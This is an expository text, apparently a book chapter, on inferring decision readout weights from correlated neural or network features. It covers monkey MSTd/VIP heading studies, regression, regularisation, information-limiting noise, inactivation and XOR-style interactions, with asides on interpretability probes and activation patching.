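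The brain could produce this pattern by always reading opposite cells according to their vestibular preference, or by ignoring them if they shared noise with congruent cells that had the same vestibular preference. Gu and colleagues built more realistic versions of both models from the responses of 129 recorded neurons, and both reproduced the pattern. In the model that ignored opposite cells, those cells still had an average choice probability of 0.62 for vestibular cues and 0.37 for vision. Choice probabilities from the two single-cue tasks therefore could not show whether the brain reads opposite cells.

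Other evidence favoured selective decoding. Recordings from 127 pairs of neurons showed that shared noise depended about equally on the similarity of visual and vestibular preferences. These two effects largely cancel in mixed pairs of one congruent and one opposite cell, so such pairs share little noise that could explain the opposite cells' choice probabilities. The pure-correlation model assumed that shared noise depended only on vestibular preferences, and it fitted the pairs significantly worse (p = 0.0003). However, the estimate for mixed pairs was imprecise. The 95% interval for the slope between noise correlation and vestibular similarity ran from −0.5 to 0.27, which includes the slope of 0.19 found in matched pairs.

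When both cues were present, the pure-correlation model split the choice probabilities of opposite cells into two clusters, one above 0.5 and one below. The selective-decoding model produced a single cluster around 0.5, which matched the real neurons.

Finally, Gu and colleagues compared the smallest change of direction that the monkeys and the models could reliably detect:

| | Vestibular cues | Vision | Both |
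|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2.03° | 2.12° | 1.44° |
| Pure-correlation model | 2.16° | 1.24° | 1.10° |
| Selective-decoding model | 2.33° | 2.40° | 1.58° |

The selective-decoding model came closer overall, but the weight it gave the opposite cells was adjustable. The value that matched the monkeys' performance also best reproduced the choice probabilities, which makes the agreement more convincing than a fit to performance alone would be.

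Gu and colleagues concluded that correlated noise is essential for choice probabilities in large populations, but that selective decoding also shapes them. They inferred that the brain reads opposite cells but gives them substantially less weight than congruent cells. This conclusion depends on the measured noise structure. When they gave opposite cells some weight but let shared noise follow vestibular preferences alone, the choice probabilities were much like those of the pure-correlation model, so the weights seemed to have little effect.

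A decision can also feed back on sensory activity. In the model that Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2018) describe in *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability*, the brain's current belief about the answer raises the activity of neurons that support that answer and lowers the activity of neurons that support the alternative. This feedback creates both shared variation and choice probabilities, even when the stimulus contains no signal. Yang and colleagues warn that noisy feedback of this kind can look like an information-limiting correlation and make a suboptimal network appear to follow the rule d′ₖ/d′.

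## Recovering readout weights from the covariance of a whole population

A feature's covariance with the decision variable d mixes its own readout weight with the weights of every feature it varies with. If we know Σ, the full table of covariances between features, we can undo the mixing. For all features at once, the relation is cov(r, d) = Σw. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives

w = Σ⁻¹ cov(r, d)

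If we have only the decision correlations C, we can still get

w ∝ Σ⁻¹SC

where S again holds the features' standard deviations. The symbol ∝ means that the weights are right relative to one another but their overall scale is unknown, because correlations don't depend on the scale of d. An experimenter who sees only two-way choices can do nearly the same calculation, since using the choice instead of d rescales every feature's covariance equally, as Wohrer and Machens show. *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* likewise concluded that experimenters can infer the weights from quantities they can measure.

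The first formula is also the standard solution to a least-squares regression of d on all the features at once. A regression coefficient is the change in d per unit change in one feature with the others held fixed, which is how we defined a readout weight.

In the spam filter that subtracts footer links from all links, the total count has a variance of 5, the footer count has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The total count's covariance with d is 1, and the footer count's is 0. The inverse of Σ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1.25), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives weights of 1 and −1. The regression recovers the footer count's full weight even though that count is uncorrelated with d.

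Regression also separates the hundred read features from the unread one that correlated with d almost as strongly. Telling them apart by correlation took about 16,000 trials. If d contains only the weighted features and a constant, regression gives weights of exactly 1 and 0 after 102 trials, enough to solve for the 101 weights and the constant. Late noise removes most of this advantage. If it doubles the variance of d, detecting a single weight of 1 with 80% power takes about 9,400 trials.

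### What the regression requires

The decision variable d has to be a linear function of the features. If it isn't, the regression returns the best linear approximation over the inputs in the sample, and its weights can change when the inputs change. The weights can even be zero for features that fully determine d, for example when d is the product of two independent features that both average zero.

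Recovering the weights also requires more trials than features, since otherwise infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. For 10,000 features, Σ has about 50 million distinct entries. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that the number of entries grows faster with population size than the number of measurements does. Estimating these entries in a brain also requires recording many neurons simultaneously, which is nearly impossible in some brain areas because of their shape.

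The most damaging failure, however, is an unrecorded feature that the decision reads. The regression then assigns its contribution to whichever recorded features vary with it. Suppose a researcher records the unread feature but only some of the hundred read ones. With unlimited trials, the estimates settle at these values:

| Read features recorded | Estimated weight of each | Estimated weight of the unread feature | Variance of d explained |
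|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 50 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 10 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 59% |
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 18% |

With half of the read features missing, the regression explains 92% of the variance of d, which many researchers would consider an excellent fit. Yet it gives the unread feature nearly half as much weight as the features the decision reads.

Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the recovered weights are right. The spam filter in the first section had a copy of its link counter that it didn't use to compute the score. If we record only the copy, the regression fits every email's score exactly but attributes the whole effect of links to the copy, which has no effect on the score.

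Wohrer and Machens worked out how much an experimenter can learn from incomplete recordings. If the experimenter records every neuron over enough trials, the readout weights are unique and ordinary regression recovers them. If no weights fit closely, the linear model is wrong.

An experimenter who records only part of the population, but more neurons than the brain reads, can still estimate how many the brain reads. This requires assuming that the brain reads some subset of neurons as well as possible and ignores the rest. Wohrer and Machens tested the method on a simulated network of 5,000 neurons with a readout from 80 of them. The best fit was 60 neurons, which was too low but within the method's margin of error. The method estimated the size of the readout but did not identify the neurons in it. If the recording contains fewer neurons than the readout, estimating even the readout's size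 requires a model of how the unrecorded neurons vary.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers often train a linear classifier to tell from brain recordings which of two conditions a person is in, then plot its weights on a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that such maps can be badly misleading. They distinguished a classifier's *filter*, its list of weights w, from its *pattern*, which lists how strongly its output is present in each recording channel. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the list of covariances between the channels and that output.

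In one of their examples, the average of channel 1 differs between the two conditions and the average of channel 2 doesn't. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because channel 2 helps cancel the noise that the two channels share. In the pattern, the condition's effect correctly appears only in channel 1.

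Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that overlapped with it in some channels made up 60%, and the rest was noise. They measured how well each method's map matched the true map of the signal:

| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no regularisation | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
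| Classifier weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the condition | 0.87 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Each channel's covariance with the condition did about as well as the patterns. The weights were large in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. These weights were also stable across datasets, so a test would have found them significant.

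Whether to use patterns or weights depends on the question. A pattern shows where a signal is present, while a weight shows how the output would change if one channel changed and the others did not. Haufe and colleagues wanted to locate brain activity, and their weights came from classifiers they had built themselves, so patterns suited their purpose. For reliance, the relevant quantity is w, because d is the network's own decision variable and w describes the network's own mechanism.

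Their motivating example is a surgeon who must avoid cutting tissue that a brain function needs, but I think patterns are a poor guide for this surgeon, because an unread copy of a signal has a strong pattern and could be removed without harm. They allow for this in their discussion, where they write that if an experimenter controls brain activity and observes the effect on behaviour, the interpretable model is one that expresses behaviour as a function of brain activity. That is a regression of the decision on the features.

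To recover the readout weights, the regression should predict the network's own output rather than the correct answer. Interpretability researchers often train a *linear probe*, which predicts the correct answer from a network's activations. The probe's weights describe a good way to read out the answer, but the network may use a different one. If our spam filter ignored footers, a probe trained to recognise spam would still give the footer count a negative weight as large as the total count's positive one. The footer count would get a weight of zero only if the regression predicted the filter's score.

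### Two features that are nearly copies

Finally, Σ must be invertible, which it is not if one feature is an exact linear combination of others. Even if a feature is only approximately a linear combination of others, small errors in the estimated covariances can cause large errors in the recovered weights.

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.99. The decision might read only the first, only the second, or the average of the two:

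| Weights | Decision correlations | Effect of averaging out the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0.99 | Removes all of the decision signal |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9975 and 0.9975 | Removes half of it |
| (0, 1) | 0.99 and 1 | Removes none of it |

The correlations differ by at most 0.01, but the effect of the ablation ranges from total to none. The decisions are also nearly the same on ordinary inputs. The d that reads only the first feature correlates at 0.9975 with the d that reads both.

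The weights are hard to recover because the difference between the two features varies very little. The sum and the difference each correspond to a direction in which the pair can vary, called an *eigenvector* of Σ, and the variance along that direction is its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvalue is 1.99 for the sum and 0.01 for the difference. Inverting Σ divides by these eigenvalues, so an error along the difference direction grows a hundredfold.

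With weights of (0.5, 0.5), both features have a covariance of 0.995 with d. If sampling error shifts the estimates to 1.000 and 0.990, the formula returns weights of (1, 0). If the errors are twice as large, it returns (1.5, −0.5), which would suggest that the second feature pushes the decision away from the answer it supports.

If d can be measured exactly and depends on nothing else, these errors cancel in the regression and three trials are enough. If d also includes late noise with a standard deviation of 1, about as much variation as the features contribute, the standard error after 100 trials is about 0.1 for the sum of the two weights and 1.4 for their difference. The data therefore give a good estimate of how much the decision relies on the pair, but almost no information about how much it relies on each feature. Distinguishing weights of (1, 0) from (0.5, 0.5) with 80% power takes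 about 1,600 trials, or ten times as many if the features correlate at 0.999.

The same calculation applies to larger populations. The standard error of a feature's weight is

s / (σᵢ √(n(1 − Rᵢ²)))

where s is the standard deviation of the late noise, n is the number of trials and Rᵢ² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. When R² is 0.98, as it is here, a weight needs 50 times as many trials as it would if the feature were independent. A feature can have a high R² even if it doesn't correlate strongly with any single other feature, because many weak predictors can add up.

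### Information-limiting correlations

Populations with very weak pairwise correlations can have a similar problem. Let s now stand for the task-relevant input, and let f′ list how much each feature's average changes per unit change in s. Information-limiting noise moves all the features along f′. If the rest of the noise has covariance Σ, the total is

Σ_total = Σ + ε f′f′ᵀ

where ε is the variance of the false change in s.

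Consider any readout that estimates s correctly on average. Its weights must satisfy wᵀf′ = 1, so that a change of one unit in s changes the estimate by one unit. The variance of its estimate is then

wᵀΣ_total w = wᵀΣw + ε(wᵀf′)² = wᵀΣw + ε

No choice of weights can affect the second term. Information about s is one divided by the variance of the best estimate, so it cannot exceed 1/ε. If I₀ is the information the population would carry without this noise, the actual information is I₀/(1 + εI₀), a formula that also appears in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*.

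Suppose each feature rises by 1 on average when s rises by 1 and has independent noise with a variance of 1, and let ε be 0.01. I₀ then equals the number of features. A thousand features carry 91 units of information and 10,000 carry 99, against a ceiling of 100.

A readout that averages any 1,000 of the 10,000 features thus loses only 8% of the information, and its typical error is about 4% larger. Two such readouts with no features in common still produce estimates that correlate at 0.91, because both estimates contain the same false change in s. The two readouts perform equally well and usually agree, but silencing the thousand features that one of them uses would abolish its decision without affecting the other's.

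Pairs of these features have correlations of only about 0.01, so they look almost independent, yet large groups of them are nearly copies of each other. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains more generally that information-limiting correlations also create redundancy, so many different sets of weights extract nearly the same information.

Measuring ε directly is hard because other shared noise is usually much larger. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* therefore looked for it indirectly, by testing whether information levels off as the number of neurons grows. The experiment recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice watching moving gratings, and repeated each stimulus hundreds of times. Shared noise reduced the information even in populations of this size.

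This may not be the only kind of noise that can impose a ceiling. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* reports that the original proof covered only certain covariances. It finds that a ceiling and this kind of noise do not always occur together, but that they do when an experimenter samples different numbers of neurons from one fixed population.

Experimenters can still learn something about the weights. If a decision depended mainly on directions in which the population barely varies, only a tiny part of each neuron's fluctuation would affect it, and decision correlations would be too small to measure. Because measured correlations are larger than that, *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* concludes that a few high-variance directions must dominate the brain's readout, and that experimenters can estimate the weights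 along them without knowing the rest of Σ. These weights apply to broad patterns of activity or, with some further assumptions, to whole groups of neurons.

### What ridge and lasso decide

When data are scarce, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to the regression. This is called *regularisation*, and it often improves predictions on new data. *Ridge* regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the *lasso* penalises the sum of their absolute values.

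For two exact copies, any two weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions, so only the penalty differs between them. The squared weights add up to 1 for (1, 0) but to 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so ridge splits the weight equally. The absolute values add up to 1 for every split without negative weights, so the lasso penalizes all of these splits equally, and which one it returns depends on details of the algorithm.

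For the near-copies that correlate at 0.99, we can compute both answers without any sampling error. Let ridge minimise half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of squared weights, and let the lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights:

| True weights | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.52, 0.43) | (0.90, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.45, 0.45) |

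Ridge regression gives almost the same estimates in the two cases. With 100 trials and the same late noise as before, the difference between its two estimated weights has a standard error of about 0.13, larger than the 0.09 difference in the first row.

Sampling error can change the lasso's result in the second row of this table, so its apparent advantage is unreliable. The lasso drops one of the features whenever their estimated covariances with d differ by more than about 0.01. With 100 trials and equal true weights, this happens in roughly half of all samples, and chance determines which feature it drops. A researcher who then reports a single important feature is mistaking an effect of the penalty and the sample for a property of the network.

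The same goes for a ridge map in which hundreds of features share the weight evenly, since ridge would produce that map from duplicates whether the network read all of them or one. Haufe and colleagues likewise argue that regularisation, though indispensable when data are scarce, doesn't make weights easier to interpret. A filter can use only a few channels to extract a signal present in many, or have non-zero weights on many channels when the signal is present in only one.

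It helps to fit the model with both penalties and repeat the fits on resampled data. If the weights of two features change from fit to fit while their sum stays the same, the data determine only the sum.

### What full access to a network changes

Several of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can record every unit in a layer, compute d exactly and run as many inputs as they like. If all the input's influence on d passes through the recorded layer, there is no late noise and no unrecorded feature. Just before the logits, researchers don't need a regression, because the model computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations with known weights.

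In a transformer, attention heads can carry information from other positions into later layers, so recording a single position may still miss part of what d depends on. A sparse autoencoder's latents leave out part of the activation. That remainder also affects the decision, and a regression on the latents alone will assign its effect to whichever latents are correlated with it.

More inputs don't help a regression separate the weights of features that are exact linear combinations of one another on every input the researcher uses. Some of these dependencies follow from how the network works. The residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier components have added, so a regression that includes both the stream and all those parts has no unique solution. Other dependencies come from the data. If every prompt in a set puts the giver's name second, a feature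 that registers the giver and one that registers the second name may have identical values throughout. The regression also can't separate the contribution of a feature that never changes from the constant term.

A researcher can estimate the separate readout weights of two nearly identical features by running more inputs, but if the features are exact copies, more prompts of the same kind don't help. The researcher then has to make the features differ, either by writing prompts that separate them or by changing one activation while leaving the other alone.

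Whether this is worth doing depends on what the researcher wants to predict. If two link counters give the same count for every ordinary email, we can predict the spam scores of those emails without knowing which counter the filter uses. We do need to know which one it uses to predict what happens if somebody deletes one of them, or if an unusual email makes their counts differ.

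## Measuring reliance by group and combining it with inactivation

Data may give a good estimate of the total weight on two near-identical features even when we can't tell from it how that weight is split between them. The same idea works for whole brain areas. Researchers can treat everything a decision takes from one area as a single quantity and estimate its weight, rather than the weight of each neuron. Lakshminarasimhan and four coauthors developed a version of this approach, called *coarse-graining*, in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* to explain two findings that seemed to conflict.

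### An area that predicts choices but can be silenced

As in Gu and colleagues' experiments, the monkeys judged whether they were heading left or right, using either vestibular cues from a moving platform or a pattern on a screen that simulated the motion. Researchers had recorded 129 neurons in MSTd and 88 in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), which also responds to self-motion. Neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, but for both kinds of cue, those in VIP had significantly larger decision correlations.

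In other experiments, researchers silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The monkeys judged their heading less accurately with MSTd silenced, but about as well as usual with VIP silenced. Because the VIP recordings and inactivations came from different animals, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues repeated the inactivation in another monkey. They injected the drug at sites where they had found neurons with high decision correlations, and performance still didn't change significantly.

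Electrical stimulation gives similar results. According to *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, weak currents in MSTd change how monkeys judge their heading from visual motion, while currents in VIP do not. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* explains that the two methods complement each other, since silencing tests whether an area is necessary and stimulation puts an artificial signal into the decision circuit. Negative results from both are therefore stronger evidence against a causal role for VIP than either would be alone. However, *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes the question as unresolved because an earlier study did find evidence for such a role.

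MSTd's importance also depends on the cue. *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* reports that manipulating MSTd strongly affects visual heading judgments but has weaker effects on vestibular ones.

### One slope per area

We can also write the optimal-readout rule, d′ₖ/d′, using *discrimination thresholds*, the smallest heading differences that a neuron's responses or an animal's choices distinguish 68% of the time. A lower threshold means better discrimination, so the predicted correlation is the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's.

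Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues regressed the measured correlations on the predicted ones, separately for each area. An optimal readout should give a slope of 1 in both areas. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Area | Slope, vestibular cues | Slope, vision |
|---|---|---|
| MSTd | 1.11 (0.83 to 1.54) | 1.24 (0.94 to 1.78) |
| VIP | 2.37 (1.97 to 3.08) | 1.98 (1.41 to 2.74) |

The slopes for MSTd are compatible with 1, but VIP neurons vary with the decision about twice as much as expected. The visual slopes cover only neurons that preferred similar headings in both senses, about half of the MSTd sample and 72% of the VIP sample.

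Simple feedback from the decision would produce a slope of 1, not 2. A neuron that received a copy of the decision would share both the decision's sensitivity to heading and its fluctuations, and the neuron's own noise would dilute both equally.

To see what a slope means, let m be the heading one would estimate from MSTd alone, and v the heading one would estimate from VIP alone. The decision variable is then an overall estimate of heading:

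d = a_M m + a_V v

Here a_M and a_V are the areas' *scaling factors*. They add up to 1, because m, v and d are all correct on average. If neurons vary with the decision only through their own area's estimate, the slope for MSTd is

β_M = cov(m, d) / var d

and the slope for VIP has v in place of m. A slope of 2.4 for VIP means that when the monkey's overall estimate is 1° too far to the right, the estimate from VIP is on average 2.4° too far to the right.

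If an area's noise is mostly information-limiting, the exact weights within the area hardly matter, so collapsing the area into one estimate loses little. How the brain combines the estimates from different areas still matters, because they can differ in accuracy.

### Combining slopes with inactivation

If the errors in m and v are independent, cov(m, d) is just a_M var m, and cov(v, d) is a_V var v. Dividing one slope by the other and rearranging gives

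a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) · (var v / var m)

Experimenters can get these variances from inactivation. Without VIP, the animal has to use m alone, so its squared threshold T₋V² equals var m. Without MSTd, its squared threshold T₋M² equals var v. Therefore

a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) · (T₋M² / T₋V²)

When both slopes are 1, losing the area with the larger scaling factor does more harm. When the slopes differ, this may not be true, so a small effect of inactivation does not by itself mean that an area has a small weight.

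If the areas share errors, the formula needs one more quantity, γ = cov(m, v) / var m:

a_M / a_V = [(β_M / β_V)(T₋M² / T₋V²) − γ] / [1 − (β_M / β_V)γ]

This quantity can greatly change the weights. Suppose the slopes are 1.1 and 2.4, and the squared thresholds are 38 without MSTd and 5 without VIP. MSTd then has 3.5 times the weight of VIP if γ is 0, 4.6 times if γ is 1, and 18 times if γ is 2. VIP's weight becomes negative when γ is just above 2.18. Nobody had measured the shared variation between MSTd and VIP, so the researchers had to make assumptions about it or infer it from the other data.

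The method extends to more areas if experimenters silence them in different combinations or to different degrees, and measure thresholds and slopes each time. In a simulation with six populations, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues recovered the correct scaling factors this way.

### Two opposite readouts that fit the data

The researchers applied the method to the vestibular data under two models of the noise. In the *extensive information* model, neurons with similar tuning share more noise, as they did in recorded pairs, and the information in the population keeps growing as neurons are added. The researchers assumed that the brain reads only the noisiest pattern of activity in each area, because an optimal readout of such a population could not produce the measured decision correlations. The *limited information* model adds information-limiting correlations.

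| | Extensive information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of MSTd's estimate | 15 | 5 |
| Error variance of VIP's estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance of the two errors | 0 | 10 |
| Size of MSTd's weight relative to VIP's, best | 2.8 ± 0.5 | 9 ± 4 |
| Size of MSTd's weight relative to VIP's, inferred | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 14 ± 7 |
| Share of available information used | under 1% with 1,000 neurons | about 80% |

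In the extensive information model, VIP's estimate is much noisier than MSTd's but gets slightly more weight. This excess weight explains why VIP's decision correlations are large and why silencing VIP does no harm. The animal loses some information but also stops relying too heavily on its worse source. With the values in the table, silencing VIP lowers the animal's threshold by about 6%, while silencing MSTd raises it by about 63%.

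The limited information model gives VIP hardly any weight. In this model γ is 2, so VIP's estimate contains twice MSTd's error plus some noise of its own. If the brain read only MSTd, the slopes would be exactly 1 for MSTd and 2 for VIP, close to the measured 1.1 and 2.4. Like the unread feature in the earlier example, VIP would then correlate strongly with the decision only because it shares MSTd's error.

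Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe this second readout as giving VIP too little weight, but the table gives only the sizes of the ratios, not their signs. At the median noise values, VIP's best weight is about −0.2, so an ideal readout would subtract some of VIP's signal to cancel the error it shares with MSTd, much as the spam filter subtracts footer links.

The researchers consider the limited information model much more likely. Under the extensive model, the brain would discard nearly all the information it has, so further training should let it recover much more. But thresholds in many perceptual tasks stop improving within a few weeks. I find this argument persuasive, although it concerns how well brains learn in general and does not test VIP's role directly.

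Neither model predicts the effect of inactivating MSTd well. The monkeys' thresholds rose by a factor of about 1.2, while the extensive model predicts 1.6 and the noise values in the limited model imply nearly 3. The drug may have silenced only part of MSTd, or a third area may contribute to the decision.

### Silencing VIP by degrees

A more informative experiment would silence VIP gradually, by varying the drug's concentration or the number of injections. In the extensive information model, the monkey's performance should improve at first. With the values above, halving VIP's contribution lowers the threshold by 14%, and cutting it to about a quarter lowers it by 18%. Silencing VIP completely brings the threshold most of the way back up. The original experiments would have missed the improvement because they compared only intact VIP with fully silenced VIP. In the limited information model,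 performance should stay about the same throughout.

A second test is to record from MSTd while VIP is inactivated. In the extensive information model, MSTd's decision correlations should roughly double, because the decision now depends on MSTd alone. In the limited information model, they should barely change, because the decision already depended almost entirely on MSTd. Recording from VIP while MSTd is inactivated would not distinguish the models, since both predict that VIP's correlations would become about 1.3 times as large.

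Neither test requires measuring noise correlations between the areas. Both assume that silencing one area either leaves the other's responses unchanged or changes them only in ways the model allows for. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that their conclusions could hold under some kinds of connection between the areas, but they did not examine recurrent networks exhaustively.

### Why a readout might let shared noise through

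One possible reason a brain would read a population along its noisiest directions is that it needs a single readout for many different stimuli.

Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and share noise. One change in the stimulus raises the first unit by 1, and a different change raises the second by 1. A *specific* readout for the first change would subtract part of the second unit's activity to cancel the shared noise, but it would then respond to the second change in the wrong direction. A *general* readout that has to detect either change can add the two units together, which lets the shared noise through. Their discriminabilities for the first change are:

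| Correlation between the units | Specific readout, d′ | General readout, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 1.09 | 0.60 |

Reducing the shared noise helps the general readout. It hurts the specific one here, because the second unit becomes less useful for cancelling noise.

Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* to investigate why animals often perform better when the average noise correlation among their sensory neurons falls. Theory predicts, however, that this average should hardly matter to a readout optimised for the task at hand.

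Their two monkeys watched a pair of striped patches flash on and off, and looked towards whichever one changed orientation. The size of the change varied among five values. A cue indicated which patch was more likely to change, so the experimenters could compare attended and unattended trials. Electrodes in V4, a visual area whose neurons respond to orientation, recorded an average of 39 units (single neurons or small clusters) at once in one monkey and 19 in the other.

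Ni and colleagues then trained two linear classifiers on the same recordings. The specific decoder learned to distinguish the middle-sized change from the starting orientation. The "monkey's decoder" learned to predict whether the monkey would report a change. The researchers tested how well each decoder could detect whether the orientation had actually changed. Attention improved the monkey's decoder much more than the specific decoder.

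The monkey's decoder also performed better when the average noise correlation was lower (r = −0.38 in one animal and −0.30 in the other). For the specific decoder, r was −0.07 and 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. These figures pool attended and unattended trials, and attention changes firing rates as well as shared noise, so they don't establish that the shared noise itself affected performance.

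The recordings had too few trials to build a readout for every orientation, so Ni and colleagues simulated two stages of visual cortex. In the simulation, a general readout depended more on shared noise than a specific one did. Attention also affected the general readout more strongly, as with the monkey's decoder. This difference disappeared when they shuffled the trials to remove the shared noise.

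They also used the real recordings to train decoders on one, two, three or four sizes of change, leaving out the middle one. The more sizes a decoder had learned, the more closely its performance followed that of the monkey's decoder from day to day (r = 0.25, p = 0.016) and the better it predicted the monkey's choices (r = 0.44, p = 0.016).

I put less weight on these last two results than their p-values would normally justify. The first comes from 96 decoders and the second from 30, but the decoders were not independent, because all were based on two monkeys and many shared training data. Training on more sizes may also have provided more trials, which would improve a decoder's weights whether or not the brain uses a general strategy.

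A general readout would help explain the poor weighting in the extensive information model, but it wouldn't show which model describes VIP. Monkeys in the heading task always had to make the same kind of judgment, so a well-trained one had less need for a general readout than a monkey that had to detect changes of unpredictable size. Ni and colleagues tested only orientation, and they leave open the possibility that something else makes the monkey's readout suboptimal.

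### How many neurons, and for how long

A scaling factor gives an area's share of the decision but not the number of neurons that contribute to it. That number is hard to estimate from an animal's sensitivity because, as with the MT estimates, counting spikes for longer can make up for having fewer neurons. Wohrer and Machens (2013), in *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks*, note that for identical, independent neurons with Poisson firing (spikes occurring at random around an average rate), the signal-to-noise ratio grows as √(wK), where K is the number of neurons and w is the time over which the brain counts their spikes. Reading 80 neurons for 50 milliseconds therefore gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as reading 40 for 100 milliseconds or 20 for 200.

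Wohrer and Machens later published a method that separates these possibilities with three statistics, including the timing of the neurons' covariance with the choice and the animal's sensitivity. The timing shows when the brain reads the neurons and for how long. Once that window is known, sensitivity constrains how many neurons the brain could be reading, but late noise complicates the estimate because a large pool with a lot of late noise can produce the same sensitivity as a small pool with little.

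The third statistic helps to separate the size of the pool from the amount of noise added later. If the brain read the whole population optimally, each neuron's covariance with the choice would be proportional to its response to the stimulus. Reading only a subset causes deviations from this proportionality, which tend to shrink as the subset grows. Late noise has little effect on these deviations.

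To fit the model, the method repeatedly draws random groups of recorded neurons and calculates each group's best readout. It then searches for the group size, the length and end of the time window, and the amount of late noise that together best reproduce the three statistics.

The 5,000-neuron simulation from the previous section also tested the estimates of timing and late noise. Wohrer and Machens recorded 170 randomly chosen neurons at a time in 15 separate runs, each with 180 repetitions of three stimuli:

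| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons read | 80 | 60 |
| Length of time window | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| End of time window | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Late noise (standard deviation, in stimulus units) | 1 | 0.25 |

The method recovered the timing to within the search's 10-millisecond resolution. It underestimated both the number of neurons and the late noise, and these errors partly offset each other because a smaller pool lowers sensitivity while less late noise raises it. The statistic that should separate the effects of pool size and late noise was also the most vulnerable to measurement error.

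Real data may break assumptions that the simulation satisfied. If the moment of decision varies from trial to trial, the covariance with choice spreads out over time, which biases the estimates. Feedback from the final choice can also add covariance after the brain has stopped reading the neurons. To handle this, Wohrer and Machens suggest comparing the measured and predicted signals only up to the estimated moment of decision.

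The method doesn't identify which neurons are in the group, so each of the 5,000 has a 1.6% chance of being among the 80. Silencing 500 of the 5,000 at random would remove about eight of the 80 and probably have a modest effect, while silencing just those 80 would abolish the readout. Scaling factors don't identify neurons either. MSTd could have the same scaling factor whether the brain reads all its neurons or a tenth of them, as long as the two readouts give nearly the same estimate.

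## Decisions that depend on combinations of features

A decision can depend on how features combine, but decision correlations, regression weights and scaling factors all treat the decision variable d as a sum of separate contributions from each feature or area.

Suppose our spam filter gives a higher score to emails whose subject line and body are in different languages. One unit is on (1) when the subject line is in French and off (0) when it is in English, and another unit does the same for the body. The score d is 1 if exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise, a function called *exclusive-or* (XOR). Among legitimate emails, let each unit be on half the time, independently of the other.

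When the subject line is in French, d is 1 for the half of the emails that have an English body. When the subject line is in English, d is again 1 for half of them. Neither unit correlates with d, but together they determine it.

### XOR and two kinds of OR

A regression on both units gives each a weight of zero, as it did when d was the product of two independent features. The slope of d = r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁r₂ with respect to r₁ is +1 when the other unit is off and −1 when it is on. The gradient at a single email therefore shows that d depends on r₁, but the average gradient over all emails is zero.

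Single-feature measures that allow for curved relationships fail too. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, note that correlation detects only linear dependence, and that squaring a variable or fitting a curve to it can sometimes get around this. Neither helps with XOR, because d has the same distribution whether the unit is on or off. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, note that the two inputs together carry one bit of information about the output, although each alone carries none. They call information that only the combination provides *synergistic*.

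Different problems arise when d is an OR of two units, meaning that it is 1 if at least one of them is on. Suppose both units detect links and always agree. Each then correlates perfectly with d, but removing either one changes none of the filter's decisions. Now suppose one unit detects links and the other detects attachments, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. Then d is 1 for three quarters of emails, and each unit's covariance with d is 1/2 − (1/2 × 3/4) = 1/8. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1/2 and (√3)/4, gives a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.577.

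The table measures reliance by removal, which here means switching a unit off:

| Decision | Correlation of each feature with d | Regression weight of each | Decisions changed by removing one | Decisions changed by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of independent features | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| OR of identical features | 1 | any two that add up to 1 | 0% | 50% |
| OR of independent features | 0.577 | 0.5 | 25% | 75% |

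Ranking the features by correlation puts the identical ones first and the XOR inputs last, while ranking them by single removal does the reverse.

Restoring features instead of removing them finds all the inputs to an OR. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes starting from an input on which both features are off, then giving one of them the value it has on another input, where it is on. In an OR, restoring either feature is enough to switch the decision on. An AND needs both features, so restoring one does nothing. Removing either one switches the decision off, so removal finds all the inputs to an AND.

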